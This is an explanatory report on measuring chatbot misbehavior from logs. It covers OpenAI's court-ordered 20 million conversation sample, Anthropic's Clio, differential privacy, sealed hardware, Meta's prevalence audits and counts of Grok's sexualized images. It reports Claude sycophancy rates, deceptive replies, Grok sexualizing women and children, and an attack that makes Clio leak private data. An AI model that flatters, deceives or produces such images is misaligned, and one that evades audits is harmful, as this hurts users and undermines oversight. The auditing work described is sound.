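The auditor would also need to know what the search had missed. The company could produce every match plus a random sample of the conversations that didn't match. If violations are rare, that sample has to be large. By the rule of three, the auditor would need to find no violations in a sample of about 2.5 million to show that a search of 20 million conversations had missed no more than 24. Even then, the company would keep about 17.5 million conversations private.

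### Anthropic's five million records

The publishers and Wang pointed to *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California copyright case in which music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic had to produce a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs, each a single message to the model and the model's reply.

The case is a weaker precedent than it appears. The two sides disputed the sample's size, but Anthropic had offered to produce it without filtering for relevance, so the judge never had to decide whether a company must hand over millions of irrelevant conversations against its will. OpenAI first made this argument when it asked Wang to reconsider her November order, saying it had not had a chance to respond earlier. She left the order in place.

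The ChatGPT sample is also more than four times as large, because its whole conversations can each contain many pairs. A single pair reveals less about a user and is enough to check whether a reply contains song lyrics, but it is often too little to judge behavior. A grader who sees only "Yes, you should do it" needs the earlier messages to know what the user was planning. An auditor should therefore ask for whole conversations only when the claim requires the context.

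At the rates the news publishers expected, 5 million records would contain 50 to 300 relevant ones. That is enough to estimate a rate to within about 28% with 50 relevant records, or 11% with 300. The publishers' own sample contained far fewer relevant records.

### What happened to the logs in 2026

OpenAI complied with the orders after Stein's ruling. Belanger (2026) reports in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the news organizations suing OpenAI were already seeking sanctions against it and asking it to retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats.

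On March 9 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the order, in which Wang also told the parties to agree on how to de-identify the logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million conversations as "recently discovered". If so, OpenAI did not know about all of its own logs when the parties were negotiating the sample.

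These 88 million are about 0.2% of 40 billion, the smallest number of retained logs consistent with the court's figure, but they could still change the result. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI added a filter to block the copying of protected books and articles. If ChatGPT copied more often without the filter, a single rate for both periods would understate how often it copied before the filter was added.

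In July the news plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversation logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools for finding their content in ChatGPT's outputs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the second accusation is true, it casts doubt on OpenAI's explanation of why it needed a sample, although a tool that works on readable logs might not work on compressed ones. In its motion, The New York Times (2026) asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying.

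PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI relied on the conversations in a September brief asking Stein to decide the news publishers' case without a trial. OpenAI's expert had searched the sample and found 24 instances of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. According to the brief, the plaintiffs' own experts found a rate of 0.00011% for the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs, or about 22 conversations. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the rate in the book authors' case at no more than 0.00007%, or 14 conversations in 20 million.

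The publishers had predicted 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, but they may have been counting more than exact copies. Finding only 24 instances makes the estimate less precise than they had planned for. The 95% interval is about 15 to 36, so the true rate in the listed logs could be about a third lower or 50% higher. Someone planning a sample should allow for the violation being much rarer than expected.

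OpenAI's critics and defenders can both use the 0.00012% rate, which sounds negligible but comes to about 48,000 copies in 40 billion conversations.

Suppose OpenAI had claimed that fewer than 1 in 100,000 consumer conversations contain a word-for-word copy of these publishers' articles. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the sample would have contained about 200 copies, so finding 24 would strongly support the claim. If users had deleted 10% of conversations, the claim would be false only if the deleted ones contained copies at least about 74 times as often as the surviving ones. An auditor can use this calculation to decide whether missing logs matter, although it assumes that the list of surviving logs was complete and that the searches caught nearly every copy.

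Experts on opposing sides apparently got very similar counts because both could search the same records, which is encouraging. They may agree less about behavior, where graders have to judge whether an answer was dishonest or harmful.

The court has not yet decided what the sample proves. In November, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Stein gave the news publishers until the 25th to seek judgment on their claims about copied output and about grounding, in which ChatGPT uses retrieved articles to write an answer. If they filed, the last brief is due on December 18.

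## Anthropic's Clio and measurement without reading conversations

The plaintiffs in the copyright case wanted the text of 20 million conversations so they could search it themselves. A regulator who needs only a violation rate could get it without the text if software inside the company graded the conversations and released only totals. Anthropic has studied the use of Claude in roughly this way since 2024, with a system originally called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights.

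### From conversations to totals

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) uses a Claude model to read each conversation in a random sample and answer set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out names and other private details. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Another Claude model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining cluster. An automated privacy check then removes clusters whose summaries still contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining titles, summaries and counts. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, by the paper's estimate.

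Clusters are good for discovering problems that nobody thought to look for. To test a behavioral claim, an auditor would instead ask a question with fixed answers, such as whether Claude pushed back on the user. Claude answers the question for each conversation and Clio counts the answers, so any mistakes Claude makes are included in the totals.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. On a second set, about harmful topics, it got 84% right. But sorting conversations by topic is different from noticing violations. In a more relevant test, people and Claude each scored 200 real conversations for harmfulness, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. Claude was therefore good at ranking conversations by harmfulness, but a correlation doesn't show how many violations it would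 miss.

According to the Clio paper, Clio cannot prove that a behavior is absent and is not useful for finding rare behaviors. At a violation rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain two or three violations, and Clio's minimum group sizes are meant to hide groups that small.

Clio can also show where another grader fails. Anthropic compared its safety filters with Claude's harm scores, topic by topic. The filters flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, and they often wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. An auditor could use the same comparison to decide which topics need the most human review.

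### Sycophancy and values in real conversations

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and in 37,657 of these someone wanted personal advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Claude's replies and found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations, or roughly 0.5% of the whole filtered sample. The rate was 25% for advice about relationships and 38% for spirituality. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when the user pushed back (18%) as when the user did not (9%).

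Sampling error is small here, since about 4,500 of the conversations concerned relationships. The 95% interval around the 25% figure is only 1.3 percentage points either way. Grading errors could matter much more. The post gives no error rates for the grader, which staff checked on a small set of conversations that users had shared as feedback. If the grader caught 80% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the true overall rate would be about 5% instead of the reported 9%. The rate for relationships would be about 27%, so Claude would still do worse on relationships.

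Anthropic used these results to train Claude Opus 4.7, and reports that the model was half as sycophantic about relationships as Opus 4.6. The comparison comes from a stress test in which both models continued conversations where earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic could measure how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in real use by repeating the original measurement on its traffic.

Another study by Anthropic found that conversations in which Claude might undermine a person's independence were rare but becoming more common. Users tended to view these exchanges favorably at the time, so an auditor who relied on complaints would miss many of them.

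Other research looks at the values Claude expresses, such as warmth or accuracy. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) drew on 700,000 conversations and identified 3,307 values. VentureBeat reported that Claude largely upheld Anthropic's stated aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, but this broad judgment doesn't show how often Claude fell short of that aim.

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, merged the list into 339 values. Claude then labeled which of them appeared in each of 309,815 conversations, split about equally among three models and 20 languages. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward warmth, while Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution and was more likely to challenge users' assumptions. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most focused on accuracy in English and Russian, even after the researchers adjusted for the task, the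 topic and the values the user expressed. The differences between models were small compared with the variation among conversations.

It is hard to tell from these results whether Claude follows Anthropic's behavioral specification. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on values and judgment than on strict rules. It endorses both warmth and honesty but does not specify how they should vary by language. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker ask about the same business plan and the Hindi speaker gets more encouragement, Claude has not clearly broken any rule. Anthropic says the values vary "in ways we didn't deliberately choose", which shows that its training has unplanned effects.

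The sycophancy results are more relevant because the constitution calls for honest guidance. By Anthropic's own grading, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships. But the constitution, like other specifications, sets a goal, so this figure measures how far Claude was from meeting it.

Anthropic also tests adherence to the constitution directly, but in constructed scenarios. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a set of notes on the method, one model invents situations in which the constitution calls for something different from ordinary good behavior, and each transcript receives scores from −3 to +3. The evaluation covers 15 dimensions, which an auditor could turn into questions for Clio to answer about a random sample of real conversations.

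### Questions from outside researchers

In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions for Clio. Each group received totals from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review the findings only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. The studies mostly concern how people use Claude. The Stanford group, for example, found that over half of conversations involved tasks with serious consequences. But a regulator could submit questions about Claude's conduct in the same way.

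Badly worded questions were the main difficulty, because nobody could read the conversations to catch the resulting errors. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how the wording of a question can inflate the number of violations found. If Claude is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, it will name a fault in every one, however trivial, so the question needs to allow an answer such as "nothing notable". Anthropic withdrew all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

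The company also altered or removed 2% to 3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, including those that described how users got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution for public research, but a regulator testing a claim about those safeguards would need the results Anthropic removed.

### Privacy that Anthropic tested but cannot prove

Clio's privacy protection depends on language models following instructions. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues ran an automated check for private information at several stages on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The check flagged about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. It was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples.

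This is good evidence that leaks are uncommon, but 5,000 conversations produce few cluster summaries. At 100 conversations per cluster, the figure used in the paper's cost estimate, there would be 50. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 summaries is compatible with a leak rate as high as about 6%.

For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the published clusters. They failed, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an outsider who added conversations to a local copy of Clio could sometimes make it reveal private details from another person's conversation. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but extremely difficult, because the attacker would not know when a study was sampling conversations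 or what its questions were.

When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorized employees can trace results to individual accounts.

Even accurate totals can reveal something about one person. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium, which implies that the remaining user was highly frustrated. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy violation unless it exposes an identifiable person, though a stricter method would prevent the inference.

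### How noise protects a conversation

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. It works by adding random noise, so that a result is almost as likely whether or not a particular conversation is in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For any two sets of data that differ by one conversation, and for any possible group of results:

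probability with one set ≤ e^ε × probability with the other set + δ

Epsilon (ε) controls the strength of the protection, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including a conversation can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions, and it can be set to zero.

If an auditor finds 50 violations in a random sample of conversations, removing one conversation can change the count by at most one. To hide that change, the auditor adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which is symmetric and sharply peaked at zero. At ε = 1, the noise shifts the count by an average of one in either direction, and by less than three about 95% of the time. A different random sample could easily have contained 43 or 57 violations, so the noise adds little to the uncertainty from sampling.

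If the count in a small subgroup is 2, the published figure has about a 7% chance of being zero or less, and the same chance of being four or more. A reader could not tell from it whether the subgroup had a problem.

Noise at this level would have little effect on the earlier test, which rejects a claimed ceiling of 0.1% if 10,000 replies contain at least 16 violations. The false-alarm rate would stay just under 5%, and the chance of catching a developer whose true rate is 0.2% would fall from 84% to about 80%.

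Protecting a whole user requires more noise, because one user may have many conversations in the sample. The auditor has to cap how much each user can add to the count and increase the noise to match. With a cap of five, the noise at ε = 1 shifts the count by five on average. The cap can also leave violations out of the count. If one user accounted for 20 of the 50, the cap would reduce the count to 35 before any noise. This problem doesn't arise when the claim is about the share of users affected, because each user counts only once.

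Each additional result reveals a little more about the conversations. By the simplest accounting, dividing a total ε of 1 among 100 counts gives each an ε of 0.01. The noise added to each count would then average 100, enough to hide a count of 50. An auditor can avoid most of this noise by limiting how many violations one conversation can contribute. With a limit of five, noise averaging five per count is enough for the same total ε. The limit would seldom change the counts, because few conversations are likely to contain violations of more than five rules.

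### Urania and its successors

Google's Urania, which Liu and colleagues introduced, is similar to Clio but has a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group and skips the small ones. For each remaining group, a language model picks up to five words per sampled conversation from a prepared list, and Urania adds noise to the word counts. A model then writes the group's summary from only the most common words, so it cannot repeat private details from the conversations.

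Urania's summaries lose detail as its privacy settings get stronger. With no noise, they covered about 91% of the topics in summaries from a simplified version of Clio. With weak privacy settings they covered 72%, and with the strongest settings tested only 8%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the weakest and strongest settings, so an uncommon kind of misbehavior could easily be missing from the groups that remain. Urania also protects only single conversations, not everything one user has written.

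Google has since applied Urania to its own chatbot. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making or editing images. All their published statistics together have an ε of at most 0.04, so including any one conversation makes any result at most about 4% more likely. They report that nearly 80% of conversations about viral trends involved pictures of people. The study describes users' requests and doesn't assess whether Gemini behaved well, but the same method could count answers to a question about its behavior.

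Random sampling helps reach such a small ε. If each conversation has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, an analysis with an ε of 1 gives the same protection as an ε of about 0.017. An auditor has to draw a sample anyway, so this extra privacy takes no additional work. But there is no extra privacy against anyone who knows which conversations are in the sample, as the news publishers did when they chose theirs from OpenAI's list.

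Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, presents a later method that is better suited to testing claims. Razeghi points out that Urania's groups depend on the data, so they may not match from one month to the next. The newer method instead counts a list of concepts fixed in advance and caps each user's total contribution. A language model writes a report from the noisy totals, and a separate program rejects any statement the totals do not support. An auditor could use violations as the concepts and compare their totals from month to month. So far Razeghi has tested the method on consumer complaints and product reviews, not chatbot logs. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict guarantees, including Urania, and improves its version of Urania by organizing the groups into a hierarchy.

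### Sealed hardware

Differential privacy protects users from whoever reads the results, but it doesn't assure a regulator that the company ran the calculation honestly. One way to get that assurance is to run the calculation in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect or alter. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed proof of exactly which program is running. The program receives encrypted logs and releases only approved totals.

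Google uses this approach for Recorder, the transcription app on its Pixel phones, as Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) describe in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. If users have agreed to help improve the app, the phone encrypts some of their transcripts and specifies which programs may process them. A key service, itself running in sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A small open-source model sorts the transcripts by topic, and another program counts the topics, adding enough noise to protect each user at ε = 1. The code is public, so outsiders can check that it matches the attestation. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) give the technical details in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

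Lagzdin and Ramage say that a model in the same environment could grade the accuracy of Recorder's summaries, which would test the app's behavior in a way that sorting recordings by topic does not. A regulator could approve a program that draws a random sample from a chatbot's logs, grades it and releases the count. The grader might have to be fairly simple, though. Google's model has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards, and the company expects richer analysis once the system can use faster chips.

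*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies sealed hardware to laboratory tests. An auditor can verify a model's results on a safety benchmark without seeing the model, and the company doesn't see the auditor's confidential data. (Attestation can also help show which model a service is running, which is a separate problem.)

The hardware is not perfectly secure. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that its method depends on the companies that make the hardware, and Lagzdin and Ramage mention "known weaknesses" in the current generation. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who points to published research on attacks. The danger is greater in an audit because the company under investigation normally owns the machines and can access them unsupervised. The regulator could require the company to send its encrypted logs to machines in someone else's data center. As another precaution, Google Research's *Private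 analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes combining sealed hardware with encrypted addition to reduce the trust placed in any single party.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets a company prove to the regulator that it did a calculation correctly without revealing any conversations. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single word. It then runs the agreed grader and publishes the count, with a proof that the count came from running that grader on those logs.

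The obstacle is that a large language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it processes, and proving that it did them correctly takes far more computing than doing them. If the proof took one minute for each graded reply, a sample of 10,000 would take one machine a week, and a million replies would take nearly two years. Proving that a company drew a sample correctly or added up the violations correctly takes much less computing. A practical system might therefore run the grader in sealed hardware and use mathematical proofs for the sampling and counting.

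### What a regulator must still trust

| Design | Input logs | Grader | Code | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio, run by the developer | Trust the developer | Trust the developer's tests | Trust the developer | Trust the developer |
| Differential privacy, run by the developer | Trust the developer | Trust the developer's tests | Trust the developer | Trust the developer |
| Sealed hardware with published code | Trust the developer | The regulator can choose and test it | Attestation shows what ran | Trust the manufacturer, and that nobody tampered with the machine |
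| Zero-knowledge proof | Trust the developer | The regulator can choose and test it | The proof shows what ran | No trust needed |

None of the designs in the table can verify that the logs were complete to begin with. If a developer deletes the worst conversations first, the sealed hardware will count only the rest. Daily fingerprints of the logs would help, because the developer could not remove a conversation undetected after learning that an audit was coming. To detect earlier deletions, the regulator could plant conversations and use the program in the sealed environment to check whether they are in the logs.

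The grader can also be wrong when a proof shows that it ran as agreed. Somebody has to measure its errors on conversations people are allowed to read, such as ones volunteered by users. These conversations may be easier or harder to grade than ordinary ones.

### Conversations that nobody keeps

Some traffic never reaches the logs. Anthropic's published Clio studies exclude business customers, including organizations whose agreements bar retention of their data, and OpenAI never stores the conversations of some business customers. A regulator can still calculate a bound on the effect of this gap. If 30% of replies go to such customers and the violation rate in the other 70% is 0.05%, a claim of under 0.1% for all traffic would be false only if the rate among the missing replies were above about 0.22%, more than four times the rate in the rest. Whether that is plausible depends on what those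 customers do with the model.

To measure the missing part, the provider would have to grade replies during use. It could select one reply in 1,000 at random, run a grader while the conversation was still in memory, add the verdict to a running total, and discard the conversation as usual. At the end of each month, it would add noise to the total and publish it. The provider could use sealed hardware to show that nothing else left the machine.

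Measurement without reading conversations may become more important as companies build services whose contents they cannot read. Google says it designed one such service, Private AI Compute, so that user data is available only to the user. InfoQ describes similar services from Apple and Meta. If these designs work as intended, the companies could not produce a sample of past conversations even under a court order, and any measurement would have to take place inside the service.

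A serious drawback of measuring at the moment of use is that the auditor cannot re-examine the conversations later, either to ask a better-worded question or to have a person review doubtful cases. The auditor would have to test the question beforehand on conversations from customers who agreed to share them, and could keep several counts under different definitions of a violation. Customers might also object that an agreement not to store their data should rule out grading it, even if only the total is kept.

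Some customers keep their own copies of conversations even when the provider does not. To check a claim about accuracy in hospitals, a regulator could ask randomly selected hospitals to grade samples of their own records under the same instructions and report only the counts. No new company or agency would read patients' records, and the provider could not choose which conversations the hospitals checked.

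## Violation rates on social platforms: Meta's audited metric and counts of Grok images

Social media companies also estimate violation rates from random samples. Meta has published such estimates for Facebook since 2018, and in 2022 it released an accounting firm's assessment of them. In January 2026, researchers used a similar method to estimate how many sexualized images the chatbot Grok had posted on the social network X, but they did so without the company's help.

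### Why Meta counts views

Meta calls its violation rate prevalence:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content ÷ estimated views of all content

Meta samples views from across Facebook or Instagram, and reviewers decide whether the content in each view broke the rules. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the share of a pollutant in the air, and notes that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one seen once.

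Suppose a site has 1,000 posts, ten of which break the rules, and each acceptable post gets 1,000 views. If moderators remove all ten bad posts after ten views each, about 0.01% of views are of bad posts. If they miss one and it gets 100,000 views, the share rises to about 9%. In both cases, 1% of posts break the rules. A reply in a private chat normally has one reader, so whether a metric counts views or replies matters only when a chatbot posts in public.

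A random sample of views also includes violations that moderators never found. In the last quarter of 2021, Facebook found 95.9% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. That figure leaves out hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users noticed. An AI developer's report that its filter caught 96% of known violations would likewise leave out the violations nobody detected.

YouTube measures rare violations by oversampling videos likely to break its rules and then correcting for the oversampling, as Liu explains in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (2019). Pinterest uses a similar method every day, with a language model as the grader, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026).

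Meta publishes only an upper limit for its rarest categories of violation. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) lists terrorist propaganda as "at most 0.05%" of Facebook views and hate speech as 0.02% to 0.03%. The upper limit depends on the sample size as well as the true rate, so these figures don't show that terrorist propaganda was more common than hate speech. By the rule of three, a random sample of 6,000 views with no violations would be enough to support a limit of 0.05%.

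Estimating the rate of a common violation to within a narrow range takes far more work. Meta estimated that bullying and harassment made up 0.11% to 0.12% of views on Facebook. If that is a 95% interval, a simple random sample would need at least about 440,000 views, even allowing for rounding. At least two people label every view in Meta's samples, and a third decides when they disagree.

This reduces mistakes but may not make them negligible. If each reviewer independently flagged 1% of acceptable views, the three-person procedure would wrongly flag about 0.03% of them, which is as high as the published rate for hate speech. If each reviewer flagged only 0.1%, the procedure would wrongly flag about 0.0003%.

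### What EY checked

Meta promised an independent assessment in August 2020 and hired the accounting firm EY. According to Sarang's *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results*, EY received full access to the data and documents it needed and to dozens of employees. Its staff inspected records, recalculated figures, questioned the people responsible and examined Meta's internal controls. One of these controls, according to Meta (2022), is to compute each metric at least twice, using separate software, and investigate any difference above 0.1%.

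In its opinion of May 6, 2022, EY found that Meta had suitable controls and had calculated the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 according to its stated criteria, "in all material respects". This is useful evidence that Meta did not invent the numbers or make a large error in adding them up.

But EY gave no assurance about Meta's rules or how its reviewers labeled content. If reviewers had missed half of the hate speech, EY's recalculation could still have matched Meta's figure. EY also expressed no opinion on the appendix that describes Meta's methods, including the three-person procedure and the statement that the samples cover parts of the service that account for more than 90% of views.

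Sarang writes that "no company should grade its own homework". By that standard the assessment was incomplete, because Meta's own reviewers still judged the content. A similar audit opinion on OpenAI's 2.1% figure for deceptive replies would confirm that OpenAI had counted its monitor's flags correctly, but not that the monitor had detected deception accurately.

### When the labels change

Meta's later reports show how much labeling can matter. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose by roughly half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives much the same explanation for increases in several categories in the previous quarter. If Meta is right, users may have seen no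 more nudity than before. Reviewers could have tested this explanation by relabeling part of the earlier sample under the new procedures.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) then showed nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to language models that find and remove more violations. That may be right, but a change in how the sample was labeled could also have contributed. If similar models remove posts and label the sample, they may miss the same violations both times, and the published rate would be too low.

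A platform's violation rate can also fall because its rules changed. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate-speech policies to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Views of these posts no longer count toward prevalence. An AI developer could likewise lower its violation rate by loosening its behavioral specification, so an auditor should grade every period against one fixed version.

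A platform can also reduce prevalence by removing more content, including posts that break no rule. Meta has therefore published a second sampled measure, precision, since December 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines it as the share of the company's enforcement actions that were correct. By mid-2026 precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in twelve was a mistake. Chatbot developers face a similar tradeoff, because a model that refuses more requests will usually break fewer rules. An auditor who measures violations should also measure how many refusals were unnecessary.

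### What the Digital Services Act adds

Meta volunteered for EY's assessment, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must also let approved researchers request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors, and give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data.

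These audits are broader than EY's, but they test whether a company has met its duties under the act, which don't include publishing a prevalence rate. The act does require platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, but *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) argues that this requirement is too vague. Using Reddit as an example, it identifies several ways to report recall (the share of violations that moderation catches) that would all fit the wording. Auditors can check a company's arithmetic under any of them, but the results may not be comparable between companies. The study recommends estimating recall with stratified sampling, which divides content into groups and samples each separately, because using a simple random sample would be very expensive.

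According to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under this part of the law. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that it had classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so in early December 2026 nobody had yet audited ChatGPT under them.

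The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. Southern (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* that OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of the function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the act's rules on risk assessment, audits and data access will apply to the function, but that its users are only a portion of ChatGPT's users. An audit limited to search could miss a conversation in which ChatGPT encourages a lonely teenager to rely on it but never runs a search. Researchers may also struggle to obtain conversations, because the act protects personal data and trade secrets.

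### Three million images in 11 days

In late December 2025, X introduced a one-click way to edit pictures with Grok. Users asked Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok generated between December 29 and January 8. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts, from which anyone can calculate the sampling error:

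| | Found in 20,000 images | Estimated total | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images | 12,995 | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualized images of children | 101 | 23,338 | 19,000 to 28,000 |

The first interval is so narrow that a larger sample would have added little. The second is wider because it depends on only 101 images.

Labeling errors matter more than sampling error. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that the center used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as its grader, with an F1 score of 95%. This score combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show whether the grader flagged too many images or too few. If all its errors were false flags, the true total would be about 2.7 million; if they were all missed images, about 3.3 million. The total could therefore be off by about 300,000 in either direction, ten times the sampling error.

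People also checked the images that appeared to show children, according to Red Hot Cyber. This would remove false flags but would not find children the model had missed, so the estimate of 23,000 is more likely to be too low than too high. A spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the whole sample "manually reviewed", but the center's table describes the analysis as "AI-assisted". If people checked only those images, "AI-assisted" is the accurate description.

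### What counted as sexualized

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the center's definition of a sexualized image, which covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as pictures of sexual fluids. An ordinary beach photograph could count under this definition. The center did not examine users' prompts, so it could not tell whether an image showed a real person or whether that person had agreed to it.

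Other publications have described the estimate in stronger terms. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, calls all 3 million images nonconsensual. Many of them surely were, but the study does not estimate how many, so its sample would not support the entry's claim if an official repeated it in a complaint.

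Two other groups counted Grok's public images and got lower percentages. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, used Google's Gemini to judge whether each image showed a person in minimal attire, and checked 100 images by hand.

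| | Dates of images examined | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000, drawn at random | Sexualized images of anyone | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000, from an incomplete collection | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

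Part of the gap between 65% and 41% exists because Conger and colleagues counted only women. In Bouchaud's collection, 81% of the images with minimal attire showed women. If that share also held for the center's sample, sexualized images of women would make up about 53% of it. The rest of the gap could be due to the reporters' deliberately conservative method, the different dates or the graders' errors. All three counts support the conclusion that sexualized images made up a large share of Grok's public output, but the exact percentage depends on the definition.

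These percentages can't be compared with Meta's prevalence, because they are shares of images and prevalence is a share of views. Grok's rate by views could be higher or lower than 65%, depending on which images were viewed most. For sexualized images of children, the number of images is arguably the better measure, since making one is a serious violation however few people see it.

### The company's policy and the regulators' response

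X and xAI did not answer requests for comment from Conger and colleagues. In mid-January X announced that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. This describes how the company responds to violations, so the number of images X left online is more relevant than the number Grok made, which cannot refute the claim directly. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. If the same share applies to all the sexualized images of children that Grok made, about 6,700 were still accessible, with a 95% interval of roughly 4,500 to 9,600.

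Outsiders need to collect public output quickly, because researchers who had started on January 15, using only posts still online, would have missed about 70% of these images.

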